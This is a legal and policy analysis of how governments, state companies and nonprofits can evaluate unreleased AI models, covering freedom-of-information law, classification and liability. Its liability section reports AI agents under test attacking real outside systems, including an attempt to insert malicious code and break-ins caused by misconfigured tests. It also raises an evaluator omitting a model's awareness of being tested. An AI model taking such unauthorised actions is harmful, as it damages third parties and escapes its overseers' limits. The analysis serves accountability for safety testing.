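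Joint testing has a longer record, but much of it concerns models that were easy to obtain. The international network of institutes used open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and Google in its first two exercises. Those exercises helped the institutes compare methods across languages, but they did not test whether a developer would give a group of governments access to an unreleased model. The British and American institutes' joint pre-release tests in 2024 are better evidence on that question.

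In a more cautious version, the foreign institute would send its tests to CAISI, which would run them and return the scores, so the institute would never access the model itself. The software for this largely exists, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that other national institutes and American evaluators already use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing framework. ENISA or a future DE-AISI could take part on the same terms as UK AISI, whatever its legal form, if the developer agreed and CAISI had the staff.

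The foreign institute would have to show its questions to another government, so it could not use some that are based on secret intelligence. It also could not immediately run a new experiment to follow up a strange answer. And it would depend on CAISI being free to share its findings, but in 2026 the White House restricted whom CAISI could talk to.

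## What each form can promise about confidentiality

A developer that lets outsiders test an unreleased model risks exposing how it built the model, which safeguards fail and when it plans to launch. These secrets can get out in four ways. A journalist or a competitor can obtain them through a freedom-of-information request. A court can order the evaluator to produce them in somebody else's lawsuit. A government evaluator can pass them to other parts of government, or an employee can leak them. No legal form protects a developer against all four. A nonprofit, for instance, doesn't have to answer public-records requests, but a litigant can subpoena it more easily than they can subpoena a federal agency.

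### American agencies

CAISI's files belong to NIST, so the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies to them. Anyone, including a rival company, can request a record, and the agency has to release it unless one of nine exemptions covers it. According to the Department of Justice's guide, Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that the government obtained "from a person" and that is confidential or privileged. Companies, nonprofits and foreign government agencies all count as persons.

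"Trade secret" has a narrow meaning here. A federal appeals court decided in 2001 that facts about how an airbag performs were not trade secrets, because they described the finished product and not how the company made it. By that reasoning, a developer's training methods would qualify as trade secrets, but a model's score on a hacking test would have to count as confidential commercial information instead.

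FOIA's Exemption 4 may not protect CAISI's score, because CAISI produces the score itself. In 1969 a federal court in New York decided that the exemption did not protect data from the Veterans Administration's hearing aid tests, because the government had obtained only the hearing aids from outside and its own staff had tested them with its own equipment. CAISI likewise gets a model from the developer, then writes the questions and marks the answers.

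Later rulings have favoured companies more. In 2004 an appeals court treated inspectors' notes on the weight, colour and sugar content of a company's raisins as information obtained from the company. In 2021 a judge in Washington let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withhold its own comments on an aircraft manufacturer's documents, because readers could have inferred what the manufacturer had submitted. A log of a model's answers and chain of thought is probably closer to the FAA's comments, since a rival could learn from it how the developer trained the model. A plain table of scores looks more like the hearing-aid data.

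A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) removes most of this doubt. The U.S. Code forbids the disclosure of secrets that the laboratory obtains from its partner. It also lets the laboratory withhold its own results for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had they come from the company. An agency can allow up to 30 years for information, such as nuclear technology, that needs longer to reach the market. The five years run from the date the laboratory produced the information, so protected documents should carry a notice with that date, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific and technical information. Few developers would need more than five years, because frontier models become outdated quickly.

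OpenAI and Anthropic may lack this protection because their agreements with CAISI are memoranda of understanding. A memorandum could still count as a CRADA if its terms met the legal definition. Otherwise, the hearing-aid problem remains.

The main protection against leaks is the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law that covers a company's processes, operations and "style of work" as well as its trade secrets. A federal employee who discloses such information without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and loses their job. The act adds little protection against a public-records request. FOIA itself authorises the release of documents that fall outside Exemption 4, so the act doesn't apply to them. For documents within the exemption, the federal appeals court in Washington has treated the act as forbidding agencies to release them voluntarily.

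The act also does little to stop officials from sharing information within the government, because it bans only disclosures that the law does not authorise, and officials generally have authority to share information for official purposes. An agency can't use FOIA's exemptions to refuse a request from Congress.

Court orders are less of a concern. Commerce Department rules forbid employees to produce records for private lawsuits without permission from the department's lawyers. State courts generally can't override a refusal, although federal courts can review one. Someone suing a developer could more easily demand the same documents from the developer.

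### Volunteered and compelled information

American courts have long disagreed about whether secrets a company volunteers deserve more protection than secrets it has to hand over. The leading case came from the nuclear power industry. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the companies operating US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects its members' plants. INPO's reports draw on candid comments from plant employees, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*. In 1982, INPO began sharing the reports with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on condition that the NRC release nothing without INPO's consent.

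In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested the reports. The NRC refused, and the group sued. Judges then applied a 1974 test, under which business information was confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to get such information in future or would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The appeals court in Washington twice found that the NRC had not proved that the reports met this test. In 1992 the full court reheard the case and ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four.

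The Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) explains the court's reasoning. The government will receive information anyway if companies are required to supply it, and mainly needs that information to be reliable, but it needs companies to remain willing to volunteer other information. The court therefore kept the 1974 test for compelled information only. Volunteered information would be exempt whenever the company did not customarily release it to the public, with no need to prove harm. INPO's reports counted as voluntary even though the NRC had the power to compel information of this kind. An AI regulator with a similar but unused power might therefore have been able to protect information that developers volunteered.

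The Supreme Court replaced this scheme in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked how much each of about 321,000 shops received through the food-stamp programme. Lower courts ordered the release because the government had not shown substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that "confidential" has its ordinary meaning of private or secret. It saw no good reason to read the word differently for volunteered and compelled information. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance is required.

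A developer that volunteers a model is still in a somewhat stronger position than one that must supply it, because officials normally promise secrecy in return for voluntary cooperation, which they don't need to do if they can compel it. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to consider whether they gave an assurance of confidentiality, which can be explicit or implied and can take the form of a letter, regulation or website notice. The confidentiality language in the June 2026 executive order might count as an assurance for models submitted under the White House framework, but a signed promise would be safer.

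A 2016 amendment to FOIA also helps developers that share information voluntarily. An agency can now withhold a record under an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. Judges in Washington, D.C., have looked for harm to the company's business and for the risk that others will stop sharing. CAISI could easily argue that developers would stop sending it models, but an agency that could fine developers for refusing would have to rely on the commercial harm. Courts elsewhere apply the requirement differently, and one in California has held that the loss of secrecy is sufficient harm.

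A current lawsuit shows how willing the government is to use the exemptions. On 7 August 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text of the White House framework in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), and it sued on 1 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government first sent 132 pages, which revealed very little. On 30 October the government refused to release anything more, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as an agreement made in September.

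The government's index lists 30 withheld records totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government withheld the seven-page framework partly on national-security grounds and partly under a 2015 law that protects cybersecurity information companies share with it. Another 28 records are messages telling developers which "trusted partners" may have early access to a model. Officials wrote these messages, but the government invoked Exemption 4 because the names came from the developers' confidential customer lists. In 2015, a judge accepted a similar argument about the names of companies in a security pilot scheme. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the new claims as of early November.

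Congress could give developers much firmer guarantees. A 2002 law protects information about the security of critical infrastructure that companies volunteer to the Department of Homeland Security. It exempts the information from FOIA, restricts what officials can use it for, keeps it out of civil lawsuits unless the company consents, and makes it a crime for officials to leak it. A similar law for model testing would address all four risks. It would have to mention FOIA expressly, because Exemption 3, reproduced in a *Statutory Appendix* filed with the Supreme Court, requires this of any secrecy law passed since 2009.

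Moving CAISI could also change whether FOIA applies to it. FOIA doesn't cover White House units that only advise the president, and a court put the National Security Council in that category in 1996. If the government moved CAISI into such a unit, journalists could no longer use FOIA to request its files, so developers would not risk losing secrets that way. However, they would be sharing those secrets with people much closer to the president.

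### Britain

UK AISI is part of a ministry, so Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Three exemptions matter most. One protects confidential information and is absolute, so officials don't have to weigh it against the public interest. But it covers only information that the ministry obtained from someone else, and only if that person could successfully sue for breach of confidence over its release. It would protect a developer's configuration files and security documents. Like Exemption 4, it is poorly suited to protecting UK AISI's own test results, except where they reveal something the developer supplied.

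The ministry would probably use the exemption for commercial interests to withhold those results. It would have to show that releasing them would harm, or would be likely to harm, the developer's commercial interests or the ministry's own, and that the public interest favoured secrecy. UK AISI can't compel anyone to supply a model, so it could plausibly argue that releasing the results would end its access. The national-security exemption also requires weighing the public interest, but a minister can sign a certificate that is normally conclusive proof that the exemption is needed. Any information from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, is exempt without that weighing.

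Britain has no general equivalent of the American Trade Secrets Act. The Official Secrets Act 1989 punishes damaging leaks about defence, intelligence and international relations, and might cover a report on a model's ability to design weapons. It wouldn't cover a leaked product launch date, though the ministry could dismiss the employee who leaked it and the developer could sue. Developers also have no statutory guarantee that UK AISI will keep their information from other departments, although the law of confidence limits what officials can do with information they received for one purpose.

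Parliament can exempt a body from public-records law altogether. It left the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a funder of high-risk research created by a 2022 act, off the list of bodies that the Freedom of Information Act covers. Ministers argued that a small agency should not spend its time answering requests. Critics pointed out that DARPA, the American defence research agency that was Britain's model for ARIA, has to answer them.

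If Parliament turned UK AISI into a statutory body like ARIA, a journalist could no longer use the Freedom of Information Act to request its test logs. The journalist could still ask the science ministry for any copies it held, so the institute would have to be careful about what it sent to ministers. A company wholly owned by the government would not be exempt, because the act covers such companies automatically.

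### The European Union

The European Commission can demand access to a model, so the developer can't insist on a promise of confidentiality first. Instead, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets and source code. An outside evaluator appointed by the Commission would have the same duty. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, must protect it against hackers, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

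Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with national authorities, and with foreign regulators that have agreed to keep it confidential. It also makes an exception when EU law allows people to reveal trade secrets, such as to report wrongdoing. Commission officials have a separate duty of professional secrecy under the EU treaties, which continues after they leave their jobs.

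A 2001 regulation gives EU citizens and residents a right to request the Commission's documents. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security. It must also refuse if release would undermine an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. For several kinds of investigation, including merger reviews, the EU's courts let the Commission presume that a whole file is confidential. The courts have not decided whether that presumption applies to AI evaluations.

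A dispute about medicines suggests that developers shouldn't assume the European Commission will keep their documents confidential. The drug company PTC Therapeutics had to submit a clinical study report to the European Medicines Agency to get a product approved. When somebody requested the report, the agency decided to release it with some passages blacked out. PTC argued that the whole report was presumptively confidential, but it lost in the EU's highest court in 2020 because it had not shown specifically how releasing each disputed passage would harm it. A developer could have to show the same for its own documents once the Commission has closed its inquiry into a model.

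### A German state-owned company

As long as DE-AISI draws on the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency, journalists can send freedom of information requests to those authorities. Getting information from a GmbH would be harder, because the federal Freedom of Information Act, in force since 2006, covers a private company only to the extent that an authority uses it to carry out public-law tasks. The request then goes to the authority. A company that only researched AI models could argue that it had no such tasks, but a company with a legal power to inspect models could hardly do so.

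Under the German act, authorities can release a trade secret only if its owner consents, however strong the public interest. This protection may matter more to a developer than whether the act applies to the company.

Journalists can also use the press laws of the German states, which entitle them to answers from public authorities. The Federal Court of Justice has applied such a law to a utility company under municipal control, so a reporter might be able to ask a state-owned evaluator whether a model had failed a test. These laws do not entitle journalists to copies of documents, and confidentiality can still justify a refusal to answer.

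A GmbH's greater weakness is that the information it holds can be passed on. Under German company law, a shareholder can demand information from the managing directors and inspect the company's books, and the company's articles can't remove this right. A ministry that owned all the shares could ask to see any test report, and its copy would be a federal record. An information barrier between DE-AISI and the regulators would therefore have to bind the ministry too. Parliament can also question the government about companies the state owns. In 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government had failed to answer members of parliament properly about Deutsche Bahn, the state-owned railway, and that the railway's private-law form did not excuse this failure.

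German criminal law punishes officials who reveal company secrets. Staff of a GmbH aren't necessarily officials, but where the company carries out public administration, the government can formally swear them to the same duty of secrecy. Doing this before the evaluator receives its first model would take little effort.

### Nonprofits

A nonprofit evaluator promises confidentiality by contract. In a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), the evaluator typically agrees to use the developer's information only for the evaluation, show it only to named staff, and return or destroy it afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a stricter arrangement for the most sensitive material, with part of the audit team viewing it on-site under a restrictive NDA. It points out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers who try to break into their systems.

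An NDA can bind the evaluator in court, which an American memorandum normally can't. It can forbid METR to pass a report to any government agency, or allow METR to send only a summary. A developer whose main concern is onward sharing therefore has reason to prefer a nonprofit. Even under an NDA, American law protects employees who confidentially report a suspected crime to the government, including when they reveal a trade secret in doing so.

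Public-records law does not apply to METR, and a government grant would not change that. The Supreme Court ruled in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) that the raw data of private researchers with federal grants were not agency records as long as no agency had obtained them. If METR gave its report to CAISI, however, anyone could request CAISI's copy. INPO, a nonprofit, was in this position because a regulator held copies of its reports, although public-records law did not cover INPO's own files.

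Subpoenas are the main weakness. In an American lawsuit, either side can demand documents from outsiders, and an NDA does not excuse them from complying. A good agreement requires the evaluator to warn the developer, which can then ask the judge to cancel the subpoena or limit who sees the documents. Judges often agree when trade secrets are involved, but the evaluator may have to pay lawyers in the meantime, which is a burden for a small organisation. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project, during its litigation with Elon Musk. None of them was a model evaluator, but an evaluator with records of a model's failures would be a more obvious target.

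If a nonprofit's employee leaks confidential information, the developer can sue both the employee and the nonprofit. Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime for anyone, punishable by up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner. The Trade Secrets Act doesn't require this proof against a CAISI employee, so government staff face a stronger criminal deterrent against careless or idealistic leaks.

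### Who may hold classified material

Classified work reverses some of these advantages, because an NDA with a developer can't give an evaluator access to classified information. To see it in the United States, a person must have a security clearance, sign an agreement with the government and need the particular information for their job. CAISI can arrange this access for its staff because it is part of a government agency.

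A company or nonprofit also needs a facility clearance, and a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it for work that requires access to classified information. The government then investigates whether foreigners own or influence the organisation, clears its senior managers, and approves its security procedures. To keep classified files, the organisation also needs suitable storage and computers. Nonprofits can qualify, and two large American ones, RAND and MITRE, have done classified research for decades.

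Foreign control would be a simpler question for METR than for Apollo, which has outside investors and began in London. Normally only American citizens can hold a security clearance, so both organizations might have to keep some of their staff from seeing the classified part of a test.

Similarly, in Britain, UK AISI can have its staff vetted as ministry employees, whereas a private company needs a government sponsor and must have its premises cleared if it is to hold secret material there. In Germany, a GmbH would count as a private body for this purpose even if the state owned it. Bitkom, which wants DE-AISI to be a GmbH, accepts that the institute would need a statute to gain access to classified material in the medium term. The federal cabinet could found the company with a quick decision, but the company would start with less access to state secrets than the cybersecurity office already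 has.

A clearance also doesn't entitle its holder to see any particular document. The intelligence agency that owns a document decides who needs it, and may choose to share it with a ministry colleague over a nonprofit that met every formal requirement. Classification keeps the results from journalists and the developer's rivals, but it can also keep them from the developer. If nobody at the company holds the right clearance, CAISI can tell the company that its model has a problem, but not exactly what the problem is.

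### One request to each kind of evaluator

Suppose an evaluator spends two weeks in March testing an unreleased model. It writes a report and keeps a log of every prompt and answer, along with the model's chain of thought and some settings the developer supplied. In April, before the launch, a journalist asks for the report and the log.

| Evaluator | Who receives the request | Law that applies | Usual time limit |
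|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | NIST | US Freedom of Information Act | 20 working days |
| UK AISI | Science ministry | UK Freedom of Information Act | 20 working days |
| Statutory body like ARIA | The body | None | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU regulation on access to documents | 15 working days |
| German state-owned company | The ministry or authority that uses it | Federal Freedom of Information Act, if it applies | One month |
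| METR | METR | None | None |

The journalist is unlikely to get the log from any of them before the launch. The report has better prospects, at least later on.

NIST would first ask the developer whether it objects to releasing the log. The developer should reply with a sworn statement about how it keeps such logs private, because judges have rejected unsworn letters as hearsay. NIST would then withhold the log under Exemption 4. It could withhold classified parts of the report under the national-security exemption and officials' internal advice under another. Withholding the scores would be hardest to justify, unless CAISI had tested the model under a CRADA and could withhold them for five years. The journalist could sue, and the judge could read the report in private and order NIST to release some of it. Protect Democracy waited 12 weeks after its request, then received a complete refusal,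 so the journalist should expect nothing before the launch and perhaps a heavily redacted report a year or more afterwards.

The British science ministry would refuse to release the log on the grounds that it was given in confidence and is commercially sensitive. If the ministry already planned to publish the report, it could ask the journalist to wait, because the Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for information intended for future publication. Otherwise it would rely on the developer's commercial interests, an argument that would weaken once the model was on sale and the public was exposed to its faults. The journalist could complain to the Information Commissioner, who enforces the act, then appeal to a tribunal, and might realistically obtain a redacted report.

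A statutory body with ARIA's exclusion could tell a journalist that the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to it. The journalist would then ask the ministry for its copy of the requested material. If the body had sent the ministry only a one-page summary, the ministry would have only that page to disclose or withhold.

The Commission would refuse to release both documents while its inquiry was open. Afterwards it would consult the developer and might release the report with the secrets removed, as in the PTC case. It would probably still withhold the log, because nearly every page could reveal something about how the model works.

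In Germany, the ministry would first have to decide whether the evaluator was carrying out a public-law task on its behalf. If not, the ministry would need to consider only documents it held itself. In either case, it would remove every trade secret unless the developer consented, which would mean withholding most of the log. It might still release the evaluator's general conclusions. The journalist could also use press law to ask whether the model had passed, and might get an answer sooner than a document.

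METR could decline without giving a reason, and its NDA would probably oblige it to withhold the log. It might still have to disclose its files if someone the model later harmed sued the developer. The claimant's lawyers could subpoena both documents, and the judge would probably let them and their experts read the log under an order to keep it secret. The journalist would then depend on someone quoting it in open court.

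## Who is liable when an evaluation goes wrong

A model under test can damage a stranger's computers, an evaluator can leak the developer's secrets, and a model that did well in testing can later hurt people who trusted the result. Developers have reason to consider these risks before they grant access, because a victim who can't recover money from the evaluator will probably sue the developer.

### What happened at UK AISI in July 2026

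UK AISI measures hacking ability by having AI agents, models that carry out many steps on their own, attack simulated networks. In July 2026 it ran one such exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full capability, it gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the maintainer rejected it. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

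The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped every run within about an hour. Later that day the institute cut off all its users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. It also told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and arranged for METR to review the incident.

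The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most testing at the end of September. By then it had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they ran, and changed how it designs them, as *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

The incident report would help a claimant's lawyer. Staff had left the test environment open to the internet, so no agent had to break out of it, and they had not told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led an agent to conclude that it could not finish the task within the rules. The institute said its settings were common practice among evaluators, which would help its defence, but it also admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved.

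Few people had much to claim for. GitHub confirmed that the agents had violated its terms, and the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler considers breach of contract perhaps the most immediate legal basis for a case. But an agent had created the account, so a court would have to decide whether the ministry had agreed to those terms. The maintainer and the other people the agents targeted had no contract with the institute. In such cases claimants usually have to rely on negligence, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*, and English courts don't award damages for negligence that merely wastes someone's time.

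Private evaluators had similar trouble. Anthropic traced four break-ins by its models to tests built by one outside partner. A misconfiguration in those tests left the models connected to the internet. Lowenstein Sandler names the partner as Irregular, a private security company. The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August pause in external cyber testing lasted about a month. Anthropic resumed testing after building an automatic filter that blocks a model's attempts to reach the open internet. A developer that fears another break-in has the same reason to suspend tests whether a ministry or a company runs them.

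### One break-in under each legal form

Suppose an engineer at an evaluator leaves a network connection open by mistake, and an agent under test gets into the servers of a small haulage company. The agent deletes the company's records and keeps its lorries off the road for three days, at a cost of £2 million.

If the engineer worked at UK AISI, the haulage company would sue the science ministry. The *Crown Proceedings Act 1947* first made the Crown, as British law calls the state, liable like a private person for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) committed by its "servants or agents". An AI agent doesn't count as one, because software has no legal personality. The act allows such a claim only if the claimant could have sued the servant personally, so the haulage company would need to show that a particular person, such as the engineer, had been careless. If everyone had followed a badly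 designed procedure, the haulage company would have a harder case against the Crown than against a private company, which can be negligent in how it organises its work.

A case about young offenders suggests how a court might see the engineer's mistake. In 1962 seven boys from a borstal, a youth prison, were working on an island in Poole Harbour. Their three supervisors allegedly went to bed, and the boys took a yacht and damaged another one. The House of Lords ruled in 1970 that the Home Office could owe the owner of the damaged yacht a duty of care, since leaving the boys unwatched made such damage likely. Leaving an agent unwatched with an open internet connection is fairly similar. However, the haulage company might not recover its lost earnings, because English courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence, and it is unclear whether deleted data counts as damaged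 property in the way a yacht does. The state could pay any damages the company did win.

If the engineer worked at CAISI and the haulage company were American, the company would have to rely on the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence where a private person would be liable. The company would have two years to file a claim with the Commerce Department, and could go to court once the department refused the claim or let six months pass without a decision. A judge would decide the case without a jury and could not award punitive damages.

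The act's most important exception protects decisions that involve a policy judgement, even a bad one. NIST could argue that allowing internet access was such a decision, because it weighed realistic testing against danger to outsiders. The argument would fail if the engineer had broken a specific rule, since nobody has discretion to ignore a binding instruction. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), which concerned a baby who caught polio from a vaccine that officials had allegedly licensed without the required test data.

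This gives an American agency an awkward incentive not to put safety rules in writing. After its incident, UK AISI began requiring staff to justify any grant of internet access. If CAISI adopted the same rule and an engineer ignored it, the victim would have a better case than if CAISI had never written the rule down.

Another exception covers misrepresentation, so a person tricked by one of CAISI's agents might get nothing. The act also excludes independent contractors' negligence, which matters if the agency hires a company such as Irregular to build its tests. And it excludes injuries suffered abroad, even if the mistake happened in Maryland, so a French haulage company could not use the act against CAISI.

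Foreign governments have immunity in American courts. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by an American in Maryland who said that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. American law makes an exception for some torts, but the court held that the whole tort must take place in the United States, and Ethiopia had sent the spyware from abroad. If UK AISI's agents harmed an American company from Britain, the company would probably face the same obstacle and have to sue in England. Nonprofits lack this immunity, but a foreign company has it if its state directly owns most of the shares, though the company can lose it over commercial dealings.

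A state-owned company is a more familiar defendant for the victim to sue, but it has less money. A German GmbH needs only €25,000 in share capital. If the evaluator had €500,000 and no insurance, and owed more than that in damages, the ministry that owned it could let it go bankrupt without paying the rest. German courts make shareholders pay only in exceptional cases, such as when the shareholders have stripped the company of its assets.

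Limited liability protects the state less well when the company exercises public authority, because Germany's constitution makes the state liable for people who do so. In 2006, a German court held Germany liable to one of the airlines whose aircraft had collided over Überlingen in 2002. The mistakes were made by Skyguide, the Swiss state-owned company controlling the airspace, but the court reasoned that controlling German airspace was the German state's job. A GmbH could likewise expose the state to claims if it had a legal power to inspect models, though it would look like any other company if it tested them only by agreement.

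METR would have to pay damages from its own assets and insurance. It could not use the American government's exceptions, and its donors would not normally owe anything. Insurance could make it better able to pay a claim than a poorly funded state company, but only if the policy covered damage by an autonomous agent. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to decide insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks, because evaluators and developers need to know what their policies cover.

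If the evaluator were immune from lawsuits or too poor to pay damages, the victim would seek them from the developer, which built the model and let the evaluator switch off its filters. The developer might therefore require proof of insurance from a nonprofit but not from a ministry. It could also insist that the tests run on its own servers, where it can cut off the evaluator's access.

### Computer-misuse law

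Breaking into a computer can also be a crime. Under Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits the basic offence by making a computer do something with intent to gain access they know is unauthorised. The engineer who left a connection open meant the agent to attack a simulated network, not a haulage company. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points to a possible gap, since the act does not clearly cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that then breaks into computers.

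The law firm adds that the next organisation will find it harder to claim it couldn't have foreseen such an intrusion. That argument is good for negligence but weaker for the basic offence, which requires actual knowledge. Staff would be at greater legal risk if they watched an agent enter a stranger's system and let it continue.

Government testers have no general defence that private testers lack. Section 10 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* exempts conduct that another law authorises or requires, which protects an intelligence officer acting under a warrant. UK AISI was not created by statute and has no power to access other people's computers, so its staff are in much the same position as Apollo's. Parliament could give a statutory evaluator that power, but would have little reason to extend it to the systems of people unconnected with the test.

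The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence work by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. The NSA is such an agency, but CAISI is not. If the White House gave the 30-day reviews to the NSA, NSA testers might have a defence that staff at CAISI and METR lack, although it would be hard to argue that an accidental break-in was "authorised". The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the act would probably have covered what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face if a human had done it, but says it is uncertain how the law applies when no human meant to get in.

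Victims can also sue under the American act if they can show a violation and at least $5,000 in losses or certain other kinds of harm. They would face the same problem of proving intent. Ordinary negligence claims against METR or Apollo look more promising, because victims would have to prove carelessness rather than intent.

### When the developer's secrets leak

A developer whose secrets leaked from CAISI would also have to overcome the government's immunity from lawsuits. The Food and Drug Administration once posted a company's manufacturing secrets for a thyroid drug on its website. In *Jerome Stevens v. FDA* (2005), the federal appeals court in Washington let the company sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, because a criminal ban on disclosing trade secrets left officials no discretion to reveal them. The same ban covers CAISI's employees, so a developer could make the same argument.

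The US Constitution provides another route, because the government must pay for private property it takes. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and that a company may be entitled to compensation if the government breaks an explicit promise to keep them secret. A developer should therefore get the promise in writing, preferably in a CRADA rather than a memorandum, because the Court of Federal Claims has treated CRADAs as enforceable contracts.

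In Britain, a developer could sue the science ministry for breach of confidence even without a contract. But the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 bars ordinary injunctions against the Crown in civil proceedings. If a developer learned that the ministry was about to send its test logs to another government, a judge could declare the transfer unlawful but could not issue an ordinary injunction to stop it. The developer might get an injunction through judicial review, in which courts examine whether a public body has acted lawfully.

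The law is simpler when the evaluator is a nonprofit. The developer could enforce its nondisclosure agreement, ask for an injunction the same week and claim its losses afterwards, but it probably couldn't collect them. If a competitor used leaked training methods to catch up by six months, the developer could lose hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than a small charity could pay. A government could afford the damages but has more legal defences.

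Developers have more to gain from an evaluator's good security than from a right to sue it. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key in March that let them use public models at its expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, and it increased its spending on security. Outsiders reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI calls the security risks of such access "poorly mapped and inadequately standardised" in Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

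An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, could fill some of these gaps. American agencies can rarely give an open-ended one, because the Antideficiency Act forbids them to commit money that Congress has not provided. British departments generally need the Treasury's approval for an unusual indemnity and must tell Parliament about large ones. The British memorandums are not binding, so a clause about losses in them would be of little use in court. Private evaluators do not publish their contracts, so outsiders don't know who pays under them. Commercial testing laboratories often limit their liability to a multiple of their fee, but that limit would be zero for an evaluator that tests for free.

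### When a good result proves wrong

The best-known case of a failed check by a private tester concerns breast implants. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Under EU law, PIP could sell implants only after a notified body, an independent organisation appointed by a government, had approved its quality system and design files. PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland, whose inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. PIP hid the industrial silicone from them. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went bankrupt, and women with the implants sought compensation from TÜV.

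Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000 from TÜV. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what a notified body had to do. In February 2017, the EU court ruled that, under the rules of the time, a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or inspect the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also said that the rules were meant to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim damages. Schmitt lost in Germany that June because there was no evidence that TÜV had had reason to be suspicious.

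French courts reached conflicting decisions on TÜV's liability. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015. In a second case, the Toulon court ordered TÜV in 2017 to pay €60 million in provisional damages to about 20,000 women. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned the 2015 decision in 2018 and sent the case to an appeal court in Paris, which held in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent from 2006 onwards. PIP's purchase records mattered greatly because they could have shown that it bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made.

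An AI evaluator could fail in a similar way. Suppose it notices that a model often says it is probably being tested, but omits this from its report and writes that the model refused every dangerous request. Under the EU court's approach, ignoring a warning sign is more serious than never looking for one. But TÜV's certificate was a legal condition of selling the implants, and it was supposed to protect patients. A report that METR writes at a developer's invitation has no such legal role. A licensed verifier (IVO) would be closer to TÜV's position.

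English courts have also considered the tester's legal form. In *The Nicholas H* (1995), a surveyor from a ship classification society let a vessel with a cracked hull continue after temporary repairs, and it sank a week later. The House of Lords refused to make the society pay for the lost cargo, partly because it was a nonprofit working for the safety of everyone at sea. But three years later the Court of Appeal held that an inspector for a flying association could owe a duty of care to a passenger injured in a light aircraft that he had passed as fit to fly. The courts were much more willing to protect people from injury than to compensate owners for lost cargo, so nonprofit evaluators have reason not to rely too heavily on *The Nicholas H*.

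American government testers have stronger protection. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), airlines and crash victims' families accused federal inspectors of carelessly certifying aircraft that later caught fire. The Supreme Court dismissed their claims because checking manufacturers' work by sampling was a policy choice by the agency. CAISI could make the same argument about which dangerous abilities it chooses to test in a two-week evaluation.

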